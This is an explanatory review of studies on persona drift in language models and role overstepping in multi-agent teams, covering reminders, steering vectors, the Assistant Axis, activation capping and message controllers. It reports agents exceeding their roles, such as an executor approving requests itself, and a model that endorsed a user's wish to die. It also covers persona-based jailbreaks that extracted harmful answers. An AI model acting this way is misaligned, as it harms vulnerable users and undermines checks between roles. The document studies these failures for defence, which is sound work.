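Most developers can't retrain their models, but they can add reminders during a conversation. *Drift No More?* tested reminders that restated the user's goal to user simulators at turns 4 and 7. The simulators' divergence from GPT-4.1 fell by only 6% to 12%, but a judge's ratings of how well they kept to their profile and goal rose by 16% to 27%. In a rewriting task, reminders lowered the estimated level of drift for Llama 3.1 8B but raised it slightly for the 70B version.

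Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) made the most detailed comparison, with the most recent models, in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*. They ran 1,200 conversations of 28 messages with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6. The model played a student with strong or moderate symptoms of ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. After every four messages, four judge models rated 18 symptoms from 0 to 3, for a total between 0 and 54.

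Leins and colleagues varied both the timing and the wording of the reminder. It came either on a fixed schedule, after the second, fourth and sixth ratings, or on an adaptive one, only when the score had moved about 4.3 points from its first value. The wording was either the complete persona, a two-sentence instruction to remember it, or a new instruction written by a monitor model. The monitor model received the symptoms that had faded and generated instructions for how the student should show them in the current situation. The software kept each reminder in the model's context for one reply and then deleted it.

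| Reminder | First score | Last score | Slowing of the decline after the second rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| "Remember your persona", fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| "Remember your persona", adaptive | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Complete persona, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Complete persona, adaptive | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific instruction, adaptive | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

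Without reminders, the student lost almost three quarters of its visible symptoms, so current models can still drift from an assigned persona. Waiting for drift before reminding the student had no clear benefit over a fixed schedule. With the two simple types of reminder, it typically took four or five reminders, compared with three on the fixed schedule.

The 87% covers only the period after the second rating, when the reminders began. Over the whole conversation, the student with specific instructions lost 7.7 points, about 61% less than the 19.9 lost without reminders. Most of the 7.7 points were lost before the first instruction arrived. Without reminders, the student lost about 2.4 points per rating after the second rating, or 12 in all, so roughly 8 of the 19.9 points were lost between the first two ratings. A correction after the first few messages might help more than several later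 ones, but the study didn't test this.

The effect of a simple reminder was brief. On the fixed schedule with the complete persona, the score rose by an average of 0.8 points in the intervals that followed a reminder and fell by 5.2 in the others. In a follow-up with five reminders, the student's final score was nearly the same as with three. Both schedules include a reminder just before the final rating, so the final score probably reflects that reminder more than the earlier ones. The effect might last longer if reminders stayed in the record, but when they were left there in the earlier hotel negotiations of *Echoing*, the agent copied them into its messages.

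The specific instructions also had an unfair advantage, because the monitor worked from the same 18 symptoms that the judges rated. The monitor also took the first rating as its target, so if the student exaggerated the symptoms at the start, it would have preserved the exaggeration. A student who has just read a list of symptoms may well mention most of them straight away, so some of the early drop could be a return to a more natural way of talking. Human raters would be better placed to judge this.

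### How much does attention explain?

If fading attention were the main cause, personas should weaken in any long conversation, because a role prompt loses its share of the text as quickly in a chat about hobbies as in a therapy session. The personas of patients and students with ADHD weakened, but those of students with a preferred learning style and chat partners did not. Something about the therapy session must add to the effect, perhaps the therapist's repeated invitations to change combined with model training that favours cheerfulness.

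The explanation is consistent with drift that slows over time. If attention is spread evenly across tokens, a role prompt's share halves as the conversation grows from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, but doesn't halve again until 4,000. The loss should therefore be steep early and gentler later, roughly as in the ADHD conversations.

The attention account predicts that reminders will help, because they put the persona back among the most recent tokens, and they do. But almost any account would predict this, since models generally follow an instruction they have just received. It is more informative to compare different reminders. Two to four sentences of specific instruction from a monitor worked much better than repeating the complete persona, even though the full persona contains far more text about the character. Models seem to have trouble applying the persona to the situation as well as remembering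 it. Leins and colleagues cite earlier experiments that point the same way, in which models asked directly about their persona kept giving answers that fitted it, while their behaviour in free conversation drifted.

Split-softmax provides the most direct test, because it changes attention without changing the text. It made LLaMA 2 follow its role prompt better, so attention to the prompt affects how well the model follows it. This doesn't prove that the loss of attention causes the drift, because more attention would strengthen the prompt's influence at any point in a conversation, and split-softmax had its best results at the beginning. Li and colleagues say they have shown only that attention to the role prompt and adherence to it decline together.

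Fading attention also can't explain what a model drifts toward as its persona weakens. LLaMA 2 moved toward its partner's instructions, whereas in *Persistent Personas?* (2025), the personality traits of role-playing models moved toward those of the same models with no persona, especially in conversations with a task to complete.

### Does the expertise go too?

A caterer agent that no longer sounds like a veteran may still be able to work out how much stock to make for sixty guests. The model learned about cooking in training, and the role prompt at most led it to use that knowledge, so losing the persona need not mean losing the knowledge. Losing the persona could still affect the answers if the model answers more carefully when it plays an expert.

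*Persistent Personas?* comes closest to measuring whether an assigned persona fades. As conversations grew longer, the models' answers to instructions written for their persona got worse relative to reference answers, while their accuracy on IFBench, a general test of following instructions, mostly showed no significant change. The persona answers may have declined because they sounded wrong for the character or because their content was wrong. IFBench can't rule out the second explanation, since it does not test knowledge of a profession.

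Drift can make an agent more expert than its persona should be. Abdulhai and colleagues mention simulated high-school students who suddenly reason like postgraduates. That would ruin a test of a tutoring program, because the student would appear to have learned something. Staying in persona may also conflict with using knowledge, since the methods that kept LLaMA 2 closer to its role prompt lowered its MMLU scores.

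None of these studies tested whether an expert persona's knowledge fades along with its manner. Researchers could have a model play an experienced caterer, continue the conversation until the manner slips, and then ask questions about catering that have right answers. They would also need to ask the same model the same questions after an equally long conversation without a persona, because long conversations might lower accuracy for other reasons.

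## Why do models slide back into the assistant's role?

Fading attention may explain why a role prompt loses influence, but not why the model returns to the assistant's role in particular. A second explanation is that training makes the assistant the model's default character. A model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of writing, so it can write as a pirate as readily as a tax adviser. In later training, called post-training, developers reward it for playing one character, the helpful assistant. If this explanation is right, the model will tend to slip back into that character when it plays any other. It should have the most trouble playing the user, because post-training teaches it to answer users rather than write as one.

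The two explanations are compatible, since a weakening role prompt could let the model return to its default. Leins and colleagues mention both in their summary of earlier research. But if the default matters, drift should lead toward the assistant whatever the persona was, and agents that play users or customers should drift more than agents that play assistants or sellers. Fading attention alone gives no reason to expect either pattern. If only attention mattered, agents with equally long role prompts would lose their roles equally fast, whatever those roles were.

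Earlier findings on the second prediction are mixed. In *Echoing*, customer agents took on the other party's role more often than seller agents did, although the study's design favoured the sellers. In CAMEL, conversations most often ended because the AI assistant had given an instruction, which is a move away from the default role.

### An agent that lost its role prompt

Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, studied what happens when a role prompt disappears. "Paul" was a personal agent that ran around the clock on Claude Opus 4.5 and received automated check-ins between messages from its user. The agent once answered a greeting by referring to Paul as someone else. The cause was a software fault, not the repetitive check-ins that Fraile Navarro first suspected. The software sent the role prompt only at the start of a session, so on later turns the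 model received the whole conversation without it.

He then reproduced the fault on purpose. It appeared in none of the 20 sessions where the software sent the persona prompt on every turn, but in 37 of the 40 where it sent the prompt only on the first turn. A single check-in had as much effect as fifteen. Restoring the prompt made the agent answer as Paul again in every session where he tried it, including five in which the agent had just treated Paul as somebody else. Some agents also seemed to recover without the prompt once the user contradicted them, but when he asked 18 of these whom he was talking to, only one answered as Paul and the others identified themselves as Claude.

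So the agent moved in a definite direction, and all at once rather than gradually. However, the test sessions ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which has its own long system prompt. That prompt stayed in place when Paul's disappeared, and it presumably specified which assistant the model was. The agent may have just followed the only role prompt remaining. The pull was also weak enough that conversation could counteract it for a while. When the last exchange before the prompt vanished was a chat with a person that contained many details about Paul, none of 20 agents lost the persona on the next turn.

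### Finding the user's part inside a model

A more direct test of the first prediction is to examine the model's activations while the role prompt is still in its context. Activations are the long lists of numbers that each layer computes for every token. Researchers can often find a direction in these numbers that corresponds to a trait or a role, and measure how far a reply's activations lie along it.

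Jeong and colleagues looked for the direction that separates a user from an assistant in Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open model. They couldn't just compare user messages with assistant messages, because the two differ in content as well as role. Instead they took 720 real conversations between people and chatbots, spread evenly over 24 topics, and had the model write a short reflection on each one twice, once as the user and once as the assistant. A judge model discarded reflections that didn't fit their role. For each conversation d, the researchers recorded the activations h at the first token of both reflections, and averaged the differences:

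v = average over all d of [h(d, user) − h(d, assistant)]

Both reflections concern the same conversation, so its topic and wording largely cancel out. What remains is the user role vector v.

To track drift, they had the model play the user in 95 conversations and measured how far each of its messages lay along v. They tried four role prompts, from a bare goal to a full profile of the user. With all four, the messages moved toward the assistant's end of v as the conversations went on.

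This is the best evidence that simulated users drift in the predicted direction, but it comes from one small model and lacks a comparison with real users, who may also write differently by their fifteenth message. Style also affects the measure. Simulators with a detailed description of the user's writing scored lower than those with only a goal, and the one description that Jeong and colleagues print asks for a formal tone and numbered lists. A simulator that followed it would sound like an assistant while staying in character. This can't explain the decline within a conversation, since the description stayed the same throughout, but it makes the height of the curve hard to interpret.

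### Pushing a model toward the user

If v really represents the user's part, adding it to the activations should make the model act more like a user. Jeong and colleagues did this at one layer while the model was reading and writing:

new h = h + α × (length of h) × v / (length of v)

With α at 0.3, the push is 30% as large as the activations. The researchers gave the model a task, such as assembling flat-pack furniture, and told it to write a request to an assistant. A judge rated how closely the request resembled a real user's message, on a scale from 1 to 5. The score rose from 1.5 without steering to 3.8 with it, and fell to 1.05 when they steered the opposite way. Human raters also found the steered requests more user-like. Part of the gain may come from copying, because stronger steering also made the model take more of its wording from the task description.

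Steering was less successful at changing decisions. The researchers showed the model 735 real conversations that users had left after the eighth turn, and asked it at every turn whether the user would continue. It predicted that the user would leave in 48% of cases without steering and 67% with the strongest steering, which Jeong and colleagues describe as stronger disengagement behaviour. But the model named the correct turn in only 4.4% of cases in both conditions, so nearly all the additional departures came too early.

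They also had the model play a student struggling with a maths problem and compared it with real students:

| Share of the student's messages that contain | Real students | Model without steering | Model with strongest steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt | 34% | 39% | 57% |
| A misunderstanding | 22% | 4% | 19% |
| A mistake | 10% | 13% | 25% |
| A question | 37% | 75% | 73% |

The unsteered model hardly ever misunderstood anything, which was unrealistic, and steering corrected this. But the steered model showed too much doubt and made too many mistakes, and it still asked too many questions, almost as many as before. A judge's rating of overall similarity to the real student rose only from 2.61 to 2.73 out of 5.

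Describing the particular student in the prompt, along with the usual length of that student's messages, raised the rating to 3.50. That comparison favors the prompt, because the description came from the same conversation that the judge used for reference. When the researchers combined the two methods, strong steering lowered the ratings of simulators that had a profile, from 3.49 to 3.20 for profiles of writing style. Steering toward users in general seems to have overridden the individual user's traits, so it is a poor way to preserve a specific trait such as a caterer's brusqueness.

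### Training a model on the user's side

In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained models to write the user's messages instead of the assistant's, using about 344,000 real conversations between people and ChatGPT. GPT-4o first summarised what the user wanted in each conversation, without the details. The models learned to open the conversation from this summary, to respond to the assistant's replies, and to write an end token when the real user had stopped. Their larger model, UserLM-8b, started from the base version of Llama 3 8B, which had not been through assistant training.

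One of their tests resembles an invitation to flip roles. The simulated user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replies that it isn't sure and asks the user for the answer. The simulated user fails if it gives an answer. In a second test, the assistant can't answer and suggests a different topic, and the simulated user passes if it sticks to its request.

| Simulated user | Did not answer its own question | Stuck to its request |
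|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 39% | 71% |
| GPT-4o mini, prompted | 80% | 89% |
| Llama 3 8B chat model, prompted | 63% | 78% |
| UserLM-8b, trained as a user | 94% | 95% |

These large differences fit the idea that a prompted chat model falls back on answering questions. However, the first column has no human baseline. A person who has just asked a quiz question might well guess the answer when pressed, so 100% isn't necessarily the right score.

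UserLM-8b was also much better at ending conversations where real users did. On a scale where 100 means an exact match, it scored 64, compared with 15 for GPT-4o mini and 1 for GPT-4o. A model that has learned to always offer another reply seems likely to fall into a courtesy loop.

Naous and colleagues' results are less clear than their conclusion that better assistants make worse simulators, which would strongly support the default explanation. GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o mini on three of their six measures, including both in the table, but better on the other three. Llama's 8B and 1B chat models also did better than each other on three measures each. Greater ability evidently doesn't solve the problem, but these comparisons don't show that it makes the problem worse.

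UserLM-8b was trained from the base version of Llama 3 8B. When the researchers repeated the user training on the chat version, the resulting model kept to the user's role as well as UserLM-8b did, but its messages were easier to recognise as machine-written. A detector of AI-written text rated them 57% likely to be human on average, against 80% for UserLM-8b and 90% for real users. The model was also somewhat worse at ending conversations where real users did, scoring 57 against UserLM-8b's 64. Assistant training therefore had effects that user training did not fully remove, but it did not prevent the model from learning to stay in the user's role. Nor had it removed the model's ability to predict what users write, since even before user training the chat version predicted real users' messages better than the base version did.

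When UserLM-8b replaced GPT-4o as the simulated user, a GPT-4o assistant's average score on coding and maths tasks fell from 74.6 to 57.4. Naous and colleagues consider the lower score more realistic. However, their software discarded any UserLM-8b message longer than 25 words, and the simulator conveyed only about 76% of the information in each task, compared with 85% for the GPT-4o simulator. Real people leave things out too, but none took part in this test, so it can't show whether 57.4 is closer to the score the assistant would get with them.

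In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small assistant by reinforcement learning, each in conversation with a different simulated user, and had 283 participants compare the results. The copy trained with a chat model prompted to act as the user won 51% of comparisons against the original assistant, no better than chance. The copy trained with a simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages won 58%. Both simulators came from the same chat model, so its assistant training did not stop it from becoming a useful simulated user after fine-tuning. In a separate test with automated judges, moving from a 14B to a 32B model helped the fine-tuned simulator but brought no clear gain for the prompted ones.

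Developers who can't train a model have to rely on instructions. *ISE* (2026), a method for generating practice conversations for agents that operate computers, includes a "perspective lock" that tells the simulated user to provide information, not request it. CAMEL's instruction "Never flip roles!" is the same kind of remedy.

### The Assistant Axis

The user role vector has the assistant at one end and the user at the other. *The Assistant Axis*, by Lu, Gallagher and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere, asks how the assistant differs from characters in general. The researchers wrote five role prompts for each of 275 characters, from consultant and teenager to ghost and swarm of insects, and had three open models answer 240 questions in character. A judge model removed answers that weren't in character. For each role, the researchers averaged the activations over the remaining answers,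 and they did the same for answers in which the model behaved normally. The axis is the difference:

Assistant Axis = (average when behaving normally) − (average of all fully played roles)

There was reason to expect that this single direction would matter. The direction along which the characters differed most ran from bards and ghosts at one end to reviewers and consultants at the other, and the default assistant sat almost at that second extreme. *Many Are My Names* (2026) builds a similar axis to study how a model's internal features for narrative and for the assistant oppose each other, but treats it only as a measuring scale, not as the one true direction.

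Steering along the axis shows that the default assistant role competes with assigned roles. When an unsteered Qwen 3 32B was told to be an economist and asked where it came from, it replied that Alibaba had developed it. When steered away from the assistant, it said it was born in São Paulo. All three models took on other identities more readily when steered this way.

Part of the default assistant persona seems to predate assistant training. Base models pushed toward the assistant end of the persona scale described themselves more often as therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals. Post-training may therefore have selected and strengthened a kind of character that models had already learned from human writing.

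### How firmly does the default hold?

The researchers tested whether models stay at the assistant's end by running conversations of up to 15 turns on four subjects. Another model played the human, and the models under test had no role prompt.

| Model | Moved furthest from the assistant | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | Therapy, and philosophy about AI | Some drift in writing, probably because users asked for particular voices |
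| Qwen 3 32B | Therapy, and philosophy about AI | Stayed close to the default in code and writing |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Philosophy about AI, more than therapy | Most stable in writing |

This drift runs in the opposite direction from the simulated user's, so models don't return to the assistant's role in every conversation. Together with the simulated patients that seemed "cured" within a few turns, it suggests that two models in a therapy session could drift in opposite directions, the patient toward the assistant's role and the therapist away from it, though nobody has measured both in one conversation.

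Where a reply fell on the axis depended more on the user's latest message than on the model's earlier position. The content of that message alone predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in the reply's position, but only 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. Requests for checklists, explanations and edits kept the models near the assistant's role, while emotional confessions and questions about the model's inner life moved them away from it.

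Practical requests could even restore the default. In one conversation, a user told Qwen to play a broker of inside information, and it complied. After several ordinary requests for explanations, its replies returned to the assistant's range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the reruns. This is a clear case of a model sliding back while its role is still in the conversation, but it is only one conversation, and the role came from a user's message rather than a system message.

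Models may eventually drift from the assistant's role even during practical work. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 recent models from ten organisations in long coding sessions and found substantial drift from the assistant's usual manner in some of them. Some drifted almost at once, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. A single reminder largely restored the assistant's manner. *The Assistant Axis* found little drift in coding conversations, but its conversations ended after 15 turns, while *ContextEcho*'s sessions ran to as many as 1,500 steps. The default also differs between models, as the separate end states that Ko and Geiping looked for would suggest.

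### Capping the drift

Constant steering toward the assistant would change every reply, including those that need no correction. Lu and colleagues instead intervene only when the activations fall below a threshold τ on the axis, a method they call activation capping:

new h = h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1, and h·v is the model's current position on it. If the threshold τ is 5 and the position is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If the position is 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2v and brings the position back up to 5. The researchers set the threshold near the position of a typical assistant reply and applied the cap in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They report no capping results for Gemma.

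The researchers tested capping on 1,100 prompts that try to extract harmful answers by assigning the model a wicked persona. Without capping, these prompts succeeded 65% to 88% of the time. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60%, which still leaves many, and did not lower performance on tests of following instructions, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. The researchers chose the best layers and threshold using these same tests, so the result is somewhat optimistic.

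The evidence on gradual drift is thinner. A capped model can't fall below the threshold in those layers, so its position on the axis can't be used to judge whether its behaviour improved. To test that, the researchers replayed a few troubling conversations with the same user messages. In one, Qwen had encouraged a user's belief that the model was awakening, and with the cap it answered more cautiously. In another, Llama had endorsed a user's wish to die, and with the cap it recognised the distress. These improvements are important, but they come from a handful of conversations that the researchers had picked because they went wrong.

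### One cap for two agents

In a role-playing framework, a cap that suits one agent may harm the other. The cook's role is close to the default assistant's, since the cook receives practical requests and fulfils them, so holding it near the assistant should help it stay a cook. The same cap would hold the caterer near a character that carries out instructions, when its job is to give them. This is an inference, because neither Lu and colleagues nor Jeong and colleagues tried capping on a pair of agents.

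Jeong and colleagues compared the user role vector with directions for 20 traits typical of assistants and found that it points away from most of them, especially from being accommodating, rational and cooperative. Capping activations to keep a model near the assistant would therefore probably suppress some of what makes it act like a user, but only some, because the vector opposes these traits only modestly. Moving a model away from the assistant isn't enough to make it a better user, either. When Lu and colleagues pushed Llama and Gemma far from the assistant, the models wrote mystical, theatrical prose, which wouldn't help an agent play an ordinary user.

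A framework calls the model separately for each reply, so it can treat the two agents differently. With an open model, it could cap the cook and leave the caterer alone, or set a minimum for the caterer along the user role vector. Nobody has reported trying the second option, and it might exaggerate the caterer's behaviour, as steering did with the maths student. The framework could also run the caterer on a model trained to act as a user. But such models imitate people who leave out details and change their demands, which is useful for testing an assistant but unhelpful for getting lunch to sixty guests.

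A caterer that only stops sounding like a user can still do its job, although its messages would look like drift on either measure. A framework needs to prevent the caterer from writing the recipe itself, and no one has yet linked that change of function to either the position on the Assistant Axis or the user role vector.

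## Do specialists in a team keep to their own jobs?

Role overstepping, in which an agent does a teammate's job, can be invisible in a team's final result but should be easy to count in transcripts. Published rates range from 1.5% to more than 80%, but the studies counted different things and tested very different models.

### What a rate of 1.5% means

The lowest figure comes from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). With the help of six expert annotators, the researchers studied seven frameworks, including ChatDev, and sorted the failures into 14 kinds, a list known as MAST. One of these is "disobey role specification", in which an agent doesn't keep to the duties and limits of its role and may end up behaving like another agent.

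In the October 2025 revision, agents disobeying their roles make up 1.5% of the failures. Repeated steps are about ten times as common, at 15.7%. Failing to recognise when to stop accounts for 12.4%, and stopping too early for 6.2%.

The 14 percentages add up to 100, so each is a share of all recorded failures, not of conversations. One conversation can contain several failures, so more than 1.5% of conversations may include a disobeyed role. But if each conversation can receive a given label only once, the share must be below 10%. Even if every conversation contained repeated steps, which make up 15.7% of failures, disobeyed roles would occur in only 1.5/15.7 of them. The difference in units therefore can't explain a rate of 46% by itself.

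The choice of model explains much more. In one comparison of 100 ChatDev transcripts per model, Cemri and colleagues found disobeyed roles in 45 transcripts with CodeLlama 7B but only 4 with Qwen2.5-Coder 32B. They used the same definition and framework for both. The second model is larger, but it is also newer and from another company, so size may not be the reason.

The more common failures are also less clear-cut than their labels suggest. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to agents that carry out investigations. With Gemini 3 Flash, repeated steps appeared in 71% of successful runs and 59% of failed ones, so some repetition is probably part of searching. The paper also reports how common each failure was among its own agents, but those percentages match MAST's to the decimal, so they don't independently confirm MAST's figures.

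MAST's categories also fit some teams better than others, since MAST is based on systems whose agents share a coordinator and workspace. Shekkizhar and colleagues, who studied agents acting for different organisations, say that repeated steps in MAST's sense don't arise when each agent keeps its own context. That seems too strong as a general rule, because MARG's agents had separate histories and still kept thanking each other until the software intervened.

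### Two executives and a similarity matrix

The 46% rate comes from Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Role Consistency in Multi-Agent Collaboration via Quantitative Role Clarity*. They studied the stage of ChatDev in which a chief executive agent and a chief product officer agent discuss what to build. They ran it on 500 software tasks with two small models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. A conversation counts as overstepping if an agent crosses the boundary of its role at least once in ten turns, so even rare slips can produce a high rate. If each turn had an independent 6% chance of a slip, 46% of conversations would contain one.

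Zhou and colleagues wanted a measure of role fidelity that they could also use in training. They start by turning each agent's role description and everything the agent wrote into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The similarity sᵢⱼ is the cosine of the angle between agent i's writing and agent j's role description. A softmax then turns each agent's similarities into shares that add up to 1:

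pᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ / τ) / [exp(sᵢ₁ / τ) + ... + exp(sᵢₙ / τ)]

The smaller the temperature τ, the more this step magnifies small differences. With τ at 0.1, a chief executive whose writing has a similarity of 0.60 to its own role and 0.46 to the product officer's gets shares of about 0.8 and 0.2. Suppose the product officer's shares are 0.3 for the chief executive's role and 0.7 for its own. Ideally, each agent would have a share of 1 for its own role and 0 for the other. The role clarity matrix M is the difference from that ideal:

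| | Chief executive's role | Product officer's role |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive's writing | 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Product officer's writing | 0.3 | 0.7 − 1 = −0.3 |

To get a single number, Zhou and colleagues take the square root of the sum of the squared entries, known as the Frobenius norm, and convert it into a score:

norm of M = √(0.04 + 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.09) = √0.26 ≈ 0.51

role clarity score = 1 / (1 + 0.51) ≈ 0.66

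Two agents that kept perfectly to their roles would score 1. They would score 0.5 if the measure did not distinguish their roles and every share was 0.5, and one third if they swapped roles completely. The untrained models scored 0.53 and 0.50, so by this measure each agent's writing was barely connected to its own role.

The training penalty is the average negative logarithm of only the diagonal shares, those for an agent's own role. In the example, it is −(ln 0.8 + ln 0.7)/2, or about 0.29. It would be 0 for perfect roles and 0.69 for indistinguishable ones. During fine-tuning, the researchers multiply this penalty by a weight λ and add it to the usual loss for predicting the next token. They train only a small set of additional weights and leave the original model unchanged.

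The example conversations for the fine-tuning came from Qwen. Zhou and colleagues generated many and kept those in which both agents had stuck to their roles and the required format. They also repeated the training without the penalty, which allows a comparison of what each part contributed:

| Model | Training | Conversations with overstepping | Role clarity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 46.4% | 0.53 |
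| Qwen2.5 7B | Examples only | 10.6% | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Examples and penalty | 8.4% | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 43.4% | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Examples only | 0.0% | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Examples and penalty | 0.2% | 0.85 |

Good examples therefore account for most of the main result, a fall from 46.4% to 8.4% for Qwen and from 43.4% to 0.2% for Llama. The penalty accounts for the last 2.2 points of Qwen's fall, or 11 conversations out of 500, which could easily be chance. Llama did worse by one conversation with the penalty than without it.

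The same comparison suggests that the score is a poor measure of role fidelity. Llama stopped overstepping entirely after training on examples alone, but its score rose by only 0.03. With the penalty, the score rose a great deal while overstepping hardly changed, probably because the model being trained also produces the embeddings of its own writing. It can therefore reduce the penalty by changing how it represents a text internally, without changing the text.

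In Qwen, training the product officer alone cut overstepping to 18.0%, while training the chief executive alone cut it only to 40.6%. In Llama, training the chief executive worked better, cutting overstepping to 0.65%, compared with 15.6% for the product officer. So developers can't assume that training the same role will work best in every model.

### What the end token can show

The overstepping rates seem to be based on one token. An agent in ChatDev ends a discussion by writing the word INFO in angle brackets with its decision. Zhou and colleagues used this token to select their training conversations, and they report every overstepping rate twice, once counting only the correct format and once also counting the word without brackets. They describe no other test for overstepping.

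It is unclear how the token indicates overstepping. If a conversation counted as a failure because the token was missing, the relaxed version, which also accepts the word without brackets, should give a lower rate. Instead, untrained Qwen's rate rises from 46.4% to 67.0%. The increase would make sense if a failure were a decision by the wrong agent, since the relaxed version detects more decisions. But Zhou and colleagues treat the token as a sign of good behaviour when they select their examples.

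ChatDev's prompts, as Cemri and colleagues describe them, also let either agent end the discussion. A product officer that uses the closing token has therefore overstepped only if it decides too early or without the chief executive's agreement, and searching for the token can't show whether it did. The search would also miss cases where the chief executive designs the whole product and leaves the product officer to write the closing line.

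After training with the penalty, Qwen's two rates are almost equal, at 8.4% and 9.0%. At least part of what the model learned was to write the token in the right format. The 46.4% looks close to the 45 transcripts that Cemri and colleagues found with CodeLlama, but the two studies may have counted different things.

Ending a discussion too early can still be a failure. Cemri and colleagues saw ChatDev's product officer do this and wrote new role prompts. ChatDev's success rate rose from 25.0% to 34.4%, or from 8 to 11 of 32 tasks. A difference of three tasks is too small to establish that the prompts helped.

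### How much does overstepping cost?

Zhou and colleagues tested the finished software on a different set of tasks, where the untrained agents overstepped their roles even more often. The "task success rate" in their abstract is an average of three scores: how complete the code is, whether it compiles, and how closely it matches the request.

| Model | Overstepping, untrained | Overstepping, trained | Quality, untrained | Quality, trained |
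|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 81.3% | 15.5% | 0.677 | 0.691 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.3% | 0% | 0.617 | 0.676 |

Qwen's quality barely improved after training, although overstepping disappeared from about two thirds of its conversations. If the whole gain in quality came from reduced overstepping, then overstepping in a conversation would lower quality by about 0.02 with Qwen and 0.09 with Llama. Qwen's programs also compiled slightly less often after training, at 95.6% compared with 97.1% before.

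One explanation is that this kind of overstepping does little harm in ChatDev. The two executives only decide what to build, and the agents that write and test the code do their own work whoever made that decision. Another is that the end token flags many harmless conversations. Either way, the study is poor evidence that teams fail because of role overstepping. Overstepping would matter more where roles are meant to check one another, for example if the agent that requests a payment also approves it.

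### Checking each message before the team reads it

A message that oversteps an agent's role can spread through a team because the other agents read it and treat it as settled. Maliha, Pramanik and Jha (2026) try to prevent this with *ATC* (Agent Trajectory Control), which holds back each message and scores how far it departs from the agent's role. A model then rewrites the message, and the software scores it again before adding it to the shared conversation. Unlike split-softmax and activation capping, *ATC* doesn't need access to the model's internals.

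Each agent has a contract, which lists what it must do and what it must not do. A verifier, for instance, may check a plan but not write one. The software also represents each role as a set of up to 16 directions in an embedding space, built from the role description and examples of good behaviour. Four terms then make up what Maliha and colleagues call role-drift energy:

energy = 1.00 × deviation + 1.00 × leakage + 0.50 × speech acts + 0.75 × contract

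Deviation is the squared length of the part of the message outside the agent's own role directions. Leakage is the squared length of the part within the directions of all the other roles. The speech-act term adds up a classifier's confidence that the message contains acts the role doesn't allow, such as delegating or approving. The contract term counts forbidden acts and missing duties.

In a pilot study, Maliha and colleagues labelled messages from two existing benchmarks by hand-written rules for role consistency and compared the averages:

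| Term | In role | Out of role | Weight | Contribution when out of role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | 0.18 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.570 |
| Leakage | 0.11 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.490 |
| Speech acts | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.180 |
| Contract | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.233 |
| Energy | 0.36 | 1.47 | | 1.473 |

The contributions add up to the reported 1.47. Deviation and leakage make up more than 70% of that total and are strongly correlated, at 0.76. Maliha and colleagues conclude that drifting agents move toward a colleague's job and not just away from their own. They may be right, but the correlation is weak evidence for this. In a team of twelve, the other eleven roles can cover up to 176 directions, so a message about the work that falls outside an agent's own 16 is quite likely to fall among them. Larger teams also get higher leakage scores for the same message, because each new role adds directions.

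For the rewrite, the software calculates a target. If z is the embedding of the original message, the target is the point z′ within the agent's own role that makes this sum as small as possible:

(distance from z′ to z)² + λ × (leakage of z′)

The first part keeps the target close to what the agent wanted to say, and the second moves it away from what other roles do. The weight λ has to be moderate because roles legitimately share some functions, such as reasoning about evidence. At λ = 0.5, a check of 100 messages from overlapping roles found harmful changes in 5.6% of cases, compared with 18.4% at λ = 2. The target is a list of numbers, but Maliha and colleagues don't make clear how a model that accepts only text uses it. For such a model, the rewrite is a request to revise the message within the role.

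Their examples show the difference between providing useful information and having the authority to make a decision. A memory writer, whose job is to store information, writes that "the user should choose option B because it is cheaper." In the rewritten message, it promises to store the fact that option B costs the least and leaves the recommendation to another agent. In another example, an executor is about to mark a request as approved in the team's shared memory. In the rewrite, it waits for the agents responsible for storage and verification.

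Some of the rewritten messages have a new problem. The memory writer now says "I will store the updated constraint", and a verifier that had started planning now says it will check the plan. These messages are fully in role, but they are flake replies unless the agents then use a tool to do what they said.

### Prompts, workflows and edited activations

Maliha and colleagues compared their controller with seven alternatives on three benchmarks. The figures below are from EntCollabBench, a set of office workflows with permissions and approvals. The first column is for ten agents that all used the same model. The teams of twelve added a policy auditor and a domain specialist and used at least five model families.

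| Method | In-role messages, ten agents | In-role messages, twelve agents | Task success, twelve agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent does everything | 68.1% | 65.8% | 55.1% |
| Role prompts only | 72.6% | 67.4% | 59.2% |
| Role field in every message | 78.9% | 72.6% | 62.9% |
| Added memory system | 77.3% | 72.1% | 65.7% |
| Activation editing, first method | 79.8% | 74.8% | 64.1% |
| Activation editing, second method | 81.4% | 76.6% | 66.3% |
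| Fixed workflow | 82.6% | 78.2% | 66.8% |
| Agent Trajectory Control | 91.8% | 93.5% | 76.4% |

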